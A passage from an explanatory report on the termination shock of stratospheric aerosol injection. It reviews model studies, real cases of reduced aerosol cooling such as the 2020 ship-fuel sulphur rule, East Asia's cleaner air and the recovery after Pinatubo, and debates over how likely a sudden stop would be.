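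The oceans were very different under the early and late programmes. With the late programme, the surface water had cooled, but the deep ocean held as much heat as in the run without SAI. It had absorbed this heat over decades and could not release it quickly. The early programme slowed the build-up of heat in the deep ocean but did not stop it.

The Atlantic circulation also did not recover under the late programme. Its currents carry warm surface water north, where it cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. In the run without SAI, the circulation lost about half its strength over the century. The early programme prevented much of this decline. The late one only stopped further weakening, and the heat carried north may have continued to fall. With less heat arriving, most of the Northern Hemisphere became colder than under the early programme, while the Southern Hemisphere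 stayed warmer.

Low salinity accounts for much of the failure. Water sinks when it is cold and salty. In the warming world, fresh water had diluted the surface of the North Atlantic, and deep sinking had stopped on both sides of Greenland's southern tip by about 2060. The weaker circulation then brought less salt north, which made the surface fresher still. After SAI began in 2080, the water became even colder than under the early programme, but it was too fresh to sink. Deep sinking did not resume, apart from one isolated year.

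A system shows hysteresis if it does not retrace its path when the cause of a change is reversed. It is not certain that this one does, because the simulation ended in 2100, only 20 years after the late programme began. A few chance years of deep sinking might bring in enough salt to restart the process, and Pflüger and colleagues leave open whether the two oceans would eventually converge.

The result implies a limit on what restarting after a stop could achieve. A lapse of a few months would barely affect the ocean. But if a programme lapsed for half a century under high emissions, new flights could lower the surface temperature to its old value within years while leaving the added heat in the deep ocean and perhaps a weakened Atlantic circulation.

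This experiment is extreme, as its designers acknowledge. It combines very high emissions with a 60-year delay and rapid cooling that nobody would sensibly choose, and in some climate models deep sinking does not shut down. *Scenarios for modeling solar radiation modification* (MacMartin, Visioni and colleagues, 2022) tested a milder case, delaying SAI by ten years under moderate emissions. The measures it checked, including the Atlantic circulation and heat in the upper 300 metres of the ocean, eventually reached the same state as with the earlier start, although ocean heat took considerably longer than ten years.

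### Are the experiments too extreme?

Critics can fairly say that modellers of termination shock have often chosen scenarios to produce a large effect. This saves computer time because a large effect is easy to distinguish from natural variability, but it can give a misleading impression of the risk. MacMartin and colleagues make this point about research on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) in general. They object to the common use of very high emissions, which no longer match expectations for climate policy, and to scenarios that assume deployment began in 2020.

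The alarming results depend mostly on assuming that emissions are very high, SAI offsets all of the warming above some level, it runs for a long time, and nobody restarts it.

McCusker tested the role of emissions and duration directly. The full model was too slow for dozens of runs, so the study turned to a simple one with a heat-absorbing ocean, tuned to behave like the full model. SAI held the total forcing at its level in the year 2000 and then stopped abruptly. The ranges in the table cover a wide span of assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases:

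| Emissions | Years of SAI | Forcing that returns at the stop | Warming over the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20 | about 1 watt per m² | 0.2 to 0.6 °C per decade |
| Very high | 80 | over 5 watts per m² | 0.6 to 2 °C per decade |
| Low | 20 to 80 | under about 2 watts per m² | below about 0.4 °C per decade |

With low emissions, stopping SAI never caused much more warming over 20 years than that scenario could produce without SAI, although the first few years of warming were still fast. A stop after 20 years of very high emissions was also fairly mild, because little masked forcing had accumulated. The size of the forcing that returned mattered more than anything else, including the sensitivity of the climate. McCusker concludes from this that SAI would be most attractive in a world with high emissions or a very sensitive climate, where losing it would also do the most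 damage.

Planners are most concerned with a future between the two emissions scenarios in the table. MacMartin and colleagues simulated a programme that began in 2035, held warming at about 1.5 °C under moderate emissions, and stopped in 2055. They estimate that the programme would need to provide roughly 1 °C of cooling by 2070 if it continued, which suggests about 0.6 °C by the time it stopped. Over the next 15 years, the temperature rose to what it would have been without SAI. This rebound took about as long as in the harsher experiments, but the temperature rose much less.

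Moderate emissions do not necessarily keep the problem small. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results of a new GeoMIP experiment with more realistic assumptions. Four models simulate the same moderate emissions and a programme designed to hold warming to about 1.5 °C for 50 years, from 2035 to 2084. The programme injects sulphur dioxide at 30 degrees north and south, with the amount adjusted every year to meet the target.

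By the last two decades the models needed an average of 12.5 million tonnes a year, well over half a Pinatubo eruption. SAI cooled the planet by 1.43 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.35 °C between models, which is more than the 1.2 °C that the dimming masked in G2. G2's greenhouse gas levels are not especially extreme either. After 50 years of 1% annual growth, carbon dioxide is about 65% above its pre-industrial level, and the real concentration is already around 50% above it.

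G6-1.5K-SAI does not include a stop. But if a programme of that length and strength ended overnight, about 1.2 °C of masked warming would return within ten years in the two-layer model. Varying the amount masked by one standard deviation either way gives a range of 0.9 to 1.5 °C. If the programme had offset only half as much, about 0.6 °C would return in the same time, which is three times Parker and Irvine's benchmark for a tolerable stop. Moderate emissions therefore postpone a severe termination shock by some decades. They prevent it only if people cut emissions and remove enough carbon dioxide before then to let the programme shrink.

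The assumption that the stop is permanent matters more. MacMartin and colleagues also simulated breaks of one and two years. The aerosol layer thinned quickly, but many other measures changed so little that observers might not be able to tell the effect from natural variability. This is plausible for a small programme. If a one-year break removes a fifth of the cooling, as in the study that SRM360 cites, a programme that masks 0.6 °C would lose 0.12 °C, about the ordinary temperature difference between one year and the next. A programme that masks 3 °C would lose 0.6 °C, which would be easy to notice. MacMartin and colleagues think interruptions are more likely than a permanent end, and they suggest that modellers study them more, including their effects on monsoons.

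The main results hold in milder scenarios. Most of the masked warming returns within 10 to 15 years under moderate as well as high emissions, and warming is still fastest on land and in the north. The threat to wildlife doesn't depend on extreme emissions either, since the climate velocities came from a moderate scenario that used less than half the sulphur dioxide G6-1.5K-SAI eventually needed. But 20-year warming rates above 1 °C per decade occur only after programmes that mask a lot of warming. Only an extreme case supports a lasting shutdown of deep sinking in the Atlantic, and regional rainfall is uncertain in every scenario.

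SAI may also affect weather extremes after it stops. In *Impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering deployment and termination on extreme climate*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined heat and heavy rain in China using G3, a GeoMIP experiment in which SAI stops under moderate emissions. Extreme heat rebounded within three to five years to higher levels than in the runs without SAI.

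The speed fits the other evidence, but the overshoot is surprising because global temperature in G2 generally approached the undimmed level from below, and in 10 of the 11 models it was still slightly lower in the final decade. One country over a few years is a small sample, and natural variability or a temporary shift in wind patterns could easily produce a hotter spell. We would need more models and longer runs to treat the overshoot as a general feature of termination.

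### Compared with ending carbon or methane removal

Like SAI, some other ways of cooling the planet need continual effort. Companies and governments are trying to remove carbon dioxide from the air and store it, and researchers are looking at ways to break down methane, a stronger but shorter-lived greenhouse gas. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when each kind of effort ends.

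Researchers used a simple climate model to simulate starting solar geoengineering, methane removal and carbon removal together in 2040. They adjusted the amounts so that each intervention exerted the same forcing, and all three cooled the planet almost equally. They then ended the interventions one at a time, over five years, beginning in 2050, 2060 or 2070.

Temperatures rebounded fastest after solar geoengineering ended, returning fully to the path they would have followed without it. They also returned fully after methane removal ended, but more slowly, which would give people more warning. Extra methane takes about 12 years to decline to 37% of its original amount, and new emissions make up a shortfall at a similar pace.

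When carbon removal stopped, the planet warmed somewhat compared with a world that kept removing carbon, because nothing was offsetting new emissions any more. But the carbon dioxide already removed stayed in storage, so part of the cooling remained. Stopping SAI, by contrast, takes away the cooling from all the years before.

The comparison assumes that carbon storage is permanent. Tanaka and colleagues did not model leaks or forest fires, and carbon in trees can return to the air even if nobody decides to stop. They also left out the side effects of specific methods. Some kinds of methane removal, for example, could worsen air pollution.

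## What real cuts in aerosol pollution show

No SAI programme has ever ended, so nobody can check the simulations of a sudden stop directly. But factories, power stations and ships also emit sulphur dioxide, and the resulting particles unintentionally cool the planet. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, cite an assessment that put this cooling at 0.4 °C in 2019. Since about 2010, China's air-pollution controls and a global limit on sulphur in ship fuel have each removed part of this cooling. A third case is the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, whose particles reached the stratosphere but stayed only briefly.

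### The 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel

On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, lowered the maximum sulphur content of ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Ships' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 80%. In *Multi-model effective radiative forcing of the 2020 sulfur cap for shipping*, Skeie, Byrom and colleagues (2024) estimate the drop at 8.7 million tonnes a year, a tenth of all human emissions of the gas.

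High-sulphur fuel fell from essentially all of the fuel sold at the port of Singapore to less than 35%, and *Lightning declines over shipping lanes following regulation of fuel sulfur emissions* (2024) describes an almost immediate drop in lightning over the shipping lanes. Ship tracks, the bright lines that exhaust leaves in low clouds, were also rarer in 2020 than at any time in recent decades, according to *Global Reduction in Ship-tracks from Sulfur Regulations for Shipping Fuel* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2022), although the pandemic contributed to that decline.

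Ship tracks form because water condenses on exhaust particles. The cloud then has more droplets, and smaller ones, which reflect more sunlight than the same water in fewer, larger drops. Cleaner fuel emits fewer of these particles and so makes clouds darker, the reverse of marine cloud brightening.

In 2024 much the same team, Yuan, Song and colleagues, published *Abrupt Reduction in Shipping Emission as an Inadvertent Geoengineering Termination Shock*. They used a NASA model to simulate how many cloud droplets the rule had removed, then calculated the loss of reflected sunlight from relationships seen in a large sample of ship tracks. They estimated a forcing of 0.2 ± 0.11 watts per square metre averaged over the ocean, or 0.14 averaged over the whole globe. The main weakness of this estimate is that the change in droplets was simulated rather than measured.

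Other groups mostly found a somewhat smaller effect. Skeie and colleagues ran four climate models and a chemical transport model with and without the 80% cut, and the average forcing equalled that from two or three years' growth in carbon dioxide. The models handle sulphur so differently that the same cut removed nearly four times as much sulphate from the air in some runs as in others. Gettelman and colleagues (2024), in *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?*, and Jordan and Henry, in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, also used climate models.

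In *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues started from satellite data instead. They trained neural networks on clouds and weather from before 2020, then used them to estimate what the clouds of 2020 to 2022 would have looked like without the rule. The real clouds reflected less sunlight than the estimated ones.

| Source | Method | Global forcing (watts per m²) |
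|---|---|---|
| Skeie and colleagues | Five models | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Satellites and neural networks, three regions | 0.074 ± 0.005 |
| Gettelman and colleagues | Three climate models | 0.12 |
| Jordan and Henry | One climate model | 0.139 ± 0.019 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Model and ship-track observations | 0.14 |
| Smith and colleagues | One climate model, different assumptions about exhaust | 0.10 to 0.41 |

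The last row comes from *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (Smith, Henry and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the recent estimates agree because the models share a mistake. Some of the sulphur leaves a ship's funnel as sulphate particles, and the paper's default model makes half of this sulphate 150 nanometres across and half 1,500. Particles measured in real exhaust are mostly smaller than 90 nanometres. With smaller particles in the model, the same mass of sulphate forms 10 to 79 times as many particles, and the forcing rises from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31. It reaches 0.41 if 10% of the sulphur leaves as particles instead of the usual 2.5%.

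Satellite data give this argument some support. In the three regions that Zhang and colleagues studied, the default model produced between a fortieth and a quarter of the forcing inferred from satellites. Even the version with the highest forcing produced only about half. Zhang and colleagues' low global figure does not contradict the argument, because it includes only the forcing in those regions, which cover about 4% of the Earth.

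The true forcing may be lower than 0.41. An anonymous referee of the paper by Smith and colleagues thought its conclusion might be overstated because it rests on one model. Robert Wood, a cloud scientist who reviewed the paper favourably, pointed out that a ship's plume spreads by only about 2 km an hour, whereas the model instantly mixes the exhaust through a grid cell more than 100 km wide. Particles in a concentrated plume may, for example, collide and merge, leaving fewer of them than the model assumes.

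### Why the temperature effect is disputed

The global temperature set a record in 2023, more than 0.2 °C above what scientists had expected from the long-term trend and known natural swings. The fuel rule was an obvious possible cause. Yuan and colleagues calculated that it would add about 0.16 °C over roughly seven years, enough to at least double the rate of warming in the 2020s. They found the 2023 record consistent with this estimate.

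Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found in *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions* that the calculation wrongly combined a forcing averaged over the ocean with a climate response for the whole globe, which inflated the warming by a factor of 1.4. They also allowed for the ocean's slow response, and estimated 0.06 to 0.10 °C of warming after seven years. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, added that Yuan and colleagues had added their estimated warming to the observed temperature of 2020, which already included some of the rule's effect.

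The averaging error also affects the widely repeated claim that the rule's forcing equals 80% of the rise in the planet's heat uptake since 2020. Yuan and colleagues got that figure by dividing their 0.2 watts per square metre by a rise of 0.25. With the global average of 0.14, the share is 56%. Both percentages are shares of the rise, not of the planet's total heat uptake.

Watson-Parris and colleagues then ran one climate model 18 times with the cut in ship emissions and 18 times without it. On average, the cut warmed the planet by 0.03 °C between 2020 and 2040, with a 5–95% range from −0.09 to 0.19 °C. They found no statistically robust warming anywhere in the first five years. Over 20 years, a small part of the North Atlantic warmed by about 0.2 °C.

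The wide range comes from natural variability, which differs from run to run. Depending on which 10 of the 18 pairs they chose, Watson-Parris and colleagues could get an average warming of 0.05 °C or an average cooling of 0.05 °C. Quaglia and Visioni had earlier used ten runs of the same model and reported 0.2 °C of warming by 2030. The two results are compatible, because warming in the larger set also peaked around 2030 and a single year is much noisier than a 20-year average.

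Eighteen pairs of runs are too few to reliably detect a 20-year average warming below about 0.05 °C, so the rule may have had an effect even though the result is indistinguishable from zero. The model also assumes the large exhaust particles that Smith and colleagues object to. If their criticism is correct, the model would underestimate the warming, and more runs would not correct this.

In the two-layer model, a sudden forcing of 0.06 to 0.14 watts per square metre warms the surface by 0.03 to 0.07 °C in ten years, and a forcing of 0.41 watts per square metre warms it by 0.2 °C. Only that highest estimate reaches Parker and Irvine's benchmark for a termination shock, an extra 0.2 °C per decade. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the rule abruptly ended some masking of warming but did not cause a termination shock by that measure.

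### East Asia's cleaner air

China's air-pollution controls removed more sulphur than the fuel rule did, and over a longer period. Since the early 2010s, annual East Asian emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by about 20 million tonnes, or 75%.

To estimate the effect on temperature, Samset and colleagues compared two sets of simulations that differed only in East Asia's aerosol emissions. The simulations came from eight climate models, with ten runs of each version per model. In the scenarios, China cut its emissions later than it really did, so they used the simulated years 2035 to 2049 to represent 2010 to 2023. In those simulated years, the difference in emissions between the two versions matched the real cut.

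The cleaner air warmed the planet by 0.07 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C between models. One model warmed by 0.15 °C and another cooled very slightly, mainly because their clouds over the North Pacific respond differently to particles. The warming was strongest near the source, at about 1 °C in eastern and northern China.

The 0.07 °C of warming from East Asia's cleanup, spread over 2010 to 2023, is 0.05 °C per decade. The planet had been warming by 0.18 °C per decade since 1980, and after 2010 the rate, with natural swings filtered out, rose to about 0.25 °C per decade. The cleanup could therefore explain most of the acceleration. Samset and colleagues treat their figure as an upper limit because they calculated it as if all the warming from the cuts had already occurred. The acceleration is itself uncertain, since the 95% range on the recent rate is ±0.06 °C per decade, nearly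 as large as the increase in the rate.

A simpler method gives a similar answer. *The role of aerosol declines in recent warming*, a Carbon Brief analysis republished by Skeptical Science, used 841 versions of a basic climate model and attributed 0.06 °C of warming between 2007 and 2025 to China's cuts, with a range of 0.02 to 0.13 °C.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at China, other land regions and shipping together in *The role of reduced aerosol masking from air pollutant emission reductions*. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2026), they attribute 52% of the acceleration in warming between 1970–2012 and 2013–2023 to the loss of aerosols. This share is smaller than the one Samset and colleagues found, although it covers more sources. The two studies cover different periods and different accelerations in warming.

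In *Recent reductions in aerosol emissions have increased Earth's energy imbalance* (2024), Hodnebrog and colleagues used climate models with observed sea temperatures and found that falling aerosol emissions increased the imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy by 0.2 ± 0.1 watts per square metre per decade between 2001 and 2019. The observed increase was close to 0.5 per decade, which the models underestimated by 10 to 40%. Park and Soden disagree that aerosols contributed much to the planet's recent heat gain. In the University of Miami's *Earth's growing heat imbalance driven more by clouds than air pollution* (2025), Soden says that changes in aerosols largely cancelled out between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres, and points to clouds and natural variability instead.

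This dispute is about how much masking the world lost overall. If particles decreased in the north and increased in the south, the global total might hardly change, but the north would still lose some of its cooling.

### The recovery after Pinatubo

Pinatubo released about as much sulphur dioxide in June 1991 as East Asia has stopped emitting each year. The eruption cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C, while East Asia's cuts have warmed it by about 0.07 °C. Most of the difference comes from altitude, because particles last about a year in the stratosphere but only days in the lower atmosphere. A tonne of sulphur dioxide therefore cools the planet far more when released at 20 km than from a chimney, so scaling up the pollution cuts tonne for tonne would not predict the effect of stopping SAI.

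After Pinatubo, measured temperatures recovered over two or three years as the particles fell out. El Niño and other natural swings overlap with the recovery, so its exact size and end date are uncertain. The planet warmed by roughly 0.2 °C a year, at least as fast as the peak of 0.14 °C a year in the earlier worked example, where a programme masking 1 °C stopped overnight.

The world has therefore already warmed briefly at about that pace, and few people remember it as a disaster. That warming returned the planet to the temperatures of 1991, which people and wildlife had known two years before. If SAI stopped after fifty years, most of the warming would take the planet beyond the temperatures people had lived with during the programme, and it would continue for a decade or more.

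A short pulse also shows little about the slow part of the climate's response. Samset and colleagues cite simulations of a lasting change in sulphur emissions, in which most of the surface temperature change came within 24 months and the rest took decades. Pinatubo's particles disappeared before that slower part developed. The eruption is good evidence for how long particles last and how the surface first responds when they go, but not for the later years of a rebound.

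| Case | Sulphur dioxide | How the cooling ended | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-fuel rule | 8 to 9 million tonnes a year | Almost overnight | 0.03 to 0.07 °C in ten years on most estimates |
| East Asia | 20 million tonnes a year | Over about a decade | 0.07 ± 0.05 °C |
| Pinatubo | 20 million tonnes, once | Over two or three years | About 0.5 °C |
| Hypothetical stop after 50 years of SAI | 12.5 million tonnes a year | Overnight | About 1.2 °C in ten years |

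The last row uses the programme in G6-1.5K-SAI, the GeoMIP experiment with moderate emissions. The warming in that row is about 17 times the estimate for East Asia, and none of the real cases involved a sudden loss of anywhere near that much long-standing cooling. The real cases do support the basic mechanism, in which cutting reflective particles exposes warming that greenhouse gases had already caused. Estimates of how fast a full rebound would be, and how it would affect rainfall or harvests, still have to come from models.

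### When it is right to end the masking

The fuel rule and China's controls were meant to protect public health, and the warming was a side effect. Wang and colleagues credit the fall in air pollution between 2013 and 2023 with "enormous public health benefits". Mongabay's *Shipping emissions reduction sheds light on marine cloud geoengineering* (2024) also describes major health gains alongside more warming.

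Keeping the pollution for its cooling would not have been worth the harm. The particles last only days, so ships and power stations would have had to keep emitting them, and people to keep breathing them, for as long as anyone wanted the cooling. Cleaner air saves lives from the start, while the warming it exposes is small so far and other measures can offset some of it. Science Media Centre Spain reports that Wang and colleagues want air-pollution policies to focus on cutting carbon dioxide and methane too.

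More of this warming is coming, though probably less from East Asia, which has under 10 million tonnes a year left to cut. Watson-Parris and colleagues expect broader cuts in aerosol emissions to have a much larger effect than the fuel rule. Ending an SAI programme could expose far more warming than cleaning up a port or a power station, and would probably do much less for health, because the particles would spend most of their time far above the air people breathe.

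## How likely a sudden stop would be

Governments had good reason to clean up ship fuel and power stations even though doing so caused some warming, but nobody would have a comparable reason to end a large SAI programme overnight. A termination shock would therefore require either a breakdown that nobody managed to repair or a decision that most of the world would think reckless.

Before 2018, few researchers had asked how a sudden stop could happen. Most simulated one without specifying a cause, or mentioned terrorism and natural disasters only in passing. Parker and Irvine examined how such events could lead to termination shock and concluded that it is much less likely than earlier work had assumed, although they did not estimate a probability. Critics mostly accept their physics but disagree with their claims about how governments would behave.

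### From interruption to shock

Parker and Irvine distinguish a forced stop, in which governments want the flights to continue but cannot keep them going, from a chosen one. Either way, several more things have to go wrong before the planet warms much:

| Cause | What else must happen |
|---|---|
| Attack on aircraft or airfields | The attackers get past the defences and disable most of the fleet, and nobody repairs or replaces it within months |
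| War, disaster or economic collapse | The countries running SAI lose the money or political order they need to continue, and no other country takes over within months |
| Political decision | Opponents of SAI gain power, prefer a sudden stop to a phase-out or a modified programme, and can keep every other country from flying |

Terrorists would find it hard to disable hundreds of aircraft spread over many airfields. Parker and Irvine suggest guarding them as countries already guard nuclear power plants and military bases. They concede that a cyberattack might disable the whole system at once. Even then, engineers would have time to repair it, and any country with spare aircraft could take over.

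That time is the buffer period, between an interruption and serious harm. Its length depends on how much warming SAI was masking. The two-layer model gives the following amounts of extra warming if nobody resumes flights after a 50-year build-up:

| Time since the last flight | Programme masking 1 °C | Programme masking 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.02 °C | 0.05 °C |
| 1 year | 0.07 °C | 0.2 °C |
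| 2 years | 0.2 °C | 0.6 °C |

The deadline for resuming is earlier than the table suggests, because the cooling keeps weakening for more than a year after a restart. To keep the extra warming below 0.2 °C throughout, a programme masking 1 °C would have to return to full strength within a little over a year, and one masking 3 °C within about five months. Both limits are probably somewhat too long, because the model underestimates how fast land warms at first.

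A backup fleet that could carry only half the old load would still roughly halve the rebound, from 0.84 to 0.42 °C over ten years in the 1 °C case. That is twice the extra warming that Parker and Irvine treat as tolerable.

The delay would also make it easy for a government that did not want to pay for a restart to put off the decision until much of the buffer had gone. Instruments would show the particle layer thinning almost at once, but for months voters and ministers would see little sign of trouble in the temperature.

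### Could anyone still afford it?

A catastrophe might leave the aircraft intact but ruin the countries that pay for them. Parker and Irvine calculate that world GDP would have to fall by over 90% before maintaining SAI cost more than 1% of the remaining output of the 20 largest economies. The $50 billion start-up cost they use would equal 1% of output if output fell from nearly $62 trillion to $5 trillion, a drop of 92%.

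If the fleet survived and the countries had to pay only the $12.5 billion a year needed to run it, the fall in GDP would have to be 98%. The United States or China could lose 70% of its GDP and still run SAI alone for less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's GDP by 21%, the First World War and Spanish influenza together by 13%, and the Great Depression by 8%.

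The result does not depend much on the cost estimate. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) puts the direct cost of a large programme at tens of billions of dollars a year, the same order of magnitude as the $50 billion estimate. Doubling the $50 billion to pay for a complete second system would lower the necessary fall in GDP only from 92% to 84%.

But the test covers only money. A country also needs pilots, fuel, sulphur and spare engines, and Horton and colleagues point out that no nation is fully self-sufficient when supply chains are so closely connected. A war that cut world output by a third could stop deliveries of a vital engine part altogether, which would make SAI impossible even if a country could still afford it.

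States that could afford to resume SAI might still be unwilling to pay for it. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon makes this objection in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* (2019), her reply to Parker and Irvine. She sees little reason to assume that states would pay, because they have failed for decades to take action on climate change that they could easily afford.

The comparison with emissions cuts is imperfect. Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the economy for benefits that arrive over decades and go mostly to other countries. Resuming SAI would cost a large state well under 1% of its GDP in normal times and would spare its own population rapid warming within a few years. McKinnon's objection applies better to preparation, because a backup fleet costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Parker and Irvine themselves mention the failed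 flood defences of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where people took too few precautions.

### Would governments be reasonable?

Spare aircraft would not help if their owners refused to fly them, but Parker and Irvine think a deliberate sudden stop is unlikely because even SAI's opponents would have reason to avoid it. People who oppose a nuclear power plant near their homes would still want engineers to decommission it safely rather than let it melt down. Similarly, a government that came to power promising to end SAI could demand a phase-out or, if the complaint was about side effects, ask for different particles or injection sites.

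They also doubt that anyone would discover, late in a programme, a side effect worse than termination shock. Harm on that scale would probably show up in tests or while the programme was growing, when stopping was still safe. This argument is reasonable for physical damage but less so for political grievances. Models give different rainfall projections for many regions, and droughts also happen without SAI. A country could sincerely blame SAI for a drought in the programme's thirtieth year, and scientists might be unable to prove it wrong.

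Parker and Irvine say their argument assumes only that politicians will avoid "wanton irrationality", not that they will be perfectly rational. Several experts responded to the argument in *Solar geoengineering*, a Carbon Brief article (McSweeney, 2018). Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, replied that "unreasonable policy decisions are made all the time". Anthony Jones of the University of Exeter thought an early end would be more likely if a country or group started SAI without global consent. Janos Pasztor, who ran an initiative on geoengineering governance, agreed that the backup hardware might be easy to build but expected agreement on how to govern it to be "a massive undertaking".

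McKinnon develops this criticism furthest. She finds the claim that "relatively simple" policies would prevent a shock optimistic in the same way as Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. She raises objections about each of the safeguards.

Spreading the system around the world makes a sudden stop less likely only if each part can work alone. Suppose that China makes the aircraft, Russia the nozzles, Iran the sulphur compounds and Canada the monitoring equipment. An earthquake or attack in any one of those countries could then stop the whole system. If each country has a one-in-ten chance of being out of action in a crisis, a system that needs all four has a 34% chance of failing. If each country instead had a complete system that could do the whole job, all four would fail in only one crisis in 10,000. This second figure assumes that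 the failures are independent, which they would not be in a world war.

McKinnon thinks the system would be harder to defend than a power plant, because the aircraft move and the factories and suppliers need protection too. Private contractors would probably own many of them. Inspectors would have to check all these defences, and rival states would have to let them in. States could avoid this problem by putting one country or a small group of countries in charge, but that would concentrate the system again.

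She expects backup fleets to create dangers of their own. Whoever could take over SAI would have great power, so states and companies might race to build fleets. Some might then sabotage the existing programme to replace it with theirs. If several had fleets, the others would have the same incentive to attack the new programme.

This is a convincing reason to expect struggles over who controls SAI, but a weaker reason to expect a termination shock. A saboteur who wants to run the programme has a strong incentive to resume flights quickly, which would preserve most of the cooling. A shock would follow only if the fighting lasted longer than the buffer period or destroyed fleets faster than anyone could replace them.

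McKinnon argues that policymakers should start from the worst outcomes, though she doesn't claim that these are the most probable. She uses a rule from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which exact probabilities stop mattering once the possible losses are massive, the mechanism that would cause them is well understood, the conditions for it are building up, and the cost of prevention is not excessive. She concludes that policymakers must not assume decades of trust between states and companies when other people would be harmed by a mistake.

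The rule is easier to apply to a world that can do without SAI. If refusing SAI would also cause massive losses, through warming that scientists understand at least as well, the same reasoning gives reason to worry about both using SAI and refusing it.

The dispute continues. In June 2026, eight years after Parker and Irvine's reply, the prominent climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte published a commentary in the Guardian titled *‘Termination shock’: trust our expert warnings on geoengineering’s planetary risks*. Pierrehumbert was one of the commentators Parker and Irvine were responding to. They cite his 2015 article for the claim that people would have to maintain SAI for centuries or longer, and for the idea that a terrorist attack could end it.

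### SAI as a means of coercion

Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, think discussions of a sudden stop should not start by assuming, as most do, that whoever runs SAI wants to cool the planet. They observe that recent US congressional hearings have often focused on whether rival powers are working on the technology, rather than on whether it would help with climate change. They also cite a British security analysis suggesting that Russia might use SAI for disruption. Lazard likewise sees states and companies increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage.

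Many researchers say that nobody could use SAI as a weapon because its effects would spread around the world and harm the user too. Möller and Young respond that a state can coerce others by threatening to use or withhold a technology. They compare SAI with uranium enrichment, which some countries control tightly to influence others. National security professionals interviewed by another research group compared SAI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whose effects are also hard to confine.

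If one country carried out most of the world's SAI, it could threaten to ground its aircraft during a trade dispute or a war. The threat would be empty if others could replace the flights within months. Backup fleets would therefore protect against blackmail as well as accidents, but a country that wanted this leverage would have a motive to stop others from building them.

A leader who threatened to stop SAI might not intend to do it, but Möller and Young use the history of nuclear weapons to show why that is little comfort. In 1983 Soviet satellites falsely detected five American missiles because of sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a malfunction and did not report an attack. Restraint depended on his intuition, even though a nuclear war would have devastated both sides. A rash order to stop SAI would be much easier to correct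 than a missile launch because the government, or another one, would have months to reverse it. That time would help after a mistake or a bluff, but not during a long war.

An opponent could also attack the cooling itself instead of the aircraft. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018) distinguishes two forms of this "counter-geoengineering": releasing a warming agent to offset the cooling, or physically disrupting the particles' effect. Both face large technical obstacles, and nobody knows whether they would work. If one did, backup aircraft would not be enough, because the opponent could undo the new cooling too. A method that cleared particles from the stratosphere would also shorten the buffer period.

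Researchers have begun to explore such conflicts through simulations with human players. ARIA funded the University of Leeds' *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies*, a £462,000 project that Young led from July 2025 to June 2026. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference session in Brighton, described a series of workshops that, unlike most war games, have no fixed rules and no winning solution. Participants work out for themselves how the main powers relate to one another and where governance might fail. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gives policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 to test their plans against.

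Such exercises can reveal a way to fail that nobody had considered. They can't establish how likely it is, because the players don't face the pressures of real office and the organisers choose the starting conditions. Möller and Young mainly want to use the exercises to find safeguards. They want something like the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which let leaders talk directly and reduced the danger of a war through misunderstanding. A similar hotline for SAI could help a government find out whether a sudden gap in another country's flights was a threat or a technical fault.

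### The double catastrophe

A global nuclear war, an unprecedented pandemic or an asteroid strike could leave no country able to fly the aircraft, and then none of the safeguards described above would work. Parker and Irvine accept that few policies would prevent a termination shock in such a case.

In 2013, Baum and colleagues used the term "double catastrophe" for a disaster that stops SAI, followed by rapid warming that strikes the survivors. Baum introduced the idea to a wider public in Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, where he complained that most research considers only one global catastrophe at a time. A society that could survive either a war or a termination shock might not survive both, and in the worst case the warming could turn a disaster into human extinction.

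The fastest warming would come in the second and third years, when survivors would be trying to grow food with damaged equipment and little trade. Lower emissions after the collapse would come too late to slow the warming much.

The economist Scott Barrett, whom Parker and Irvine cite, questioned how much suffering a termination shock would add after a global nuclear war. Parker and Irvine take the danger more seriously but reply that SAI is not unique. People already depend on modern farming and medicine, and losing either would also make a global catastrophe worse, but few people see that as a reason to give them up.

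This reply shows that double catastrophes are not unique to SAI, but the comparison has limits. After a disaster, a smaller population needs less food, and people can grow some of it by hand. But the cooling needed to offset a given amount of warming does not depend on how many people survive, and a village cannot supply its own share. A termination shock would also add to the harm by striking farms that were already failing.

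Eight billion people also cannot do without modern farming, whereas governments can still decide whether to depend on SAI and how heavily. Parker and Irvine leave open whether the risk could be great enough to rule out SAI above a certain size. Stopping a programme that masked only a few tenths of a degree of warming would add little to the harm from any catastrophe.

### Who could resume in time

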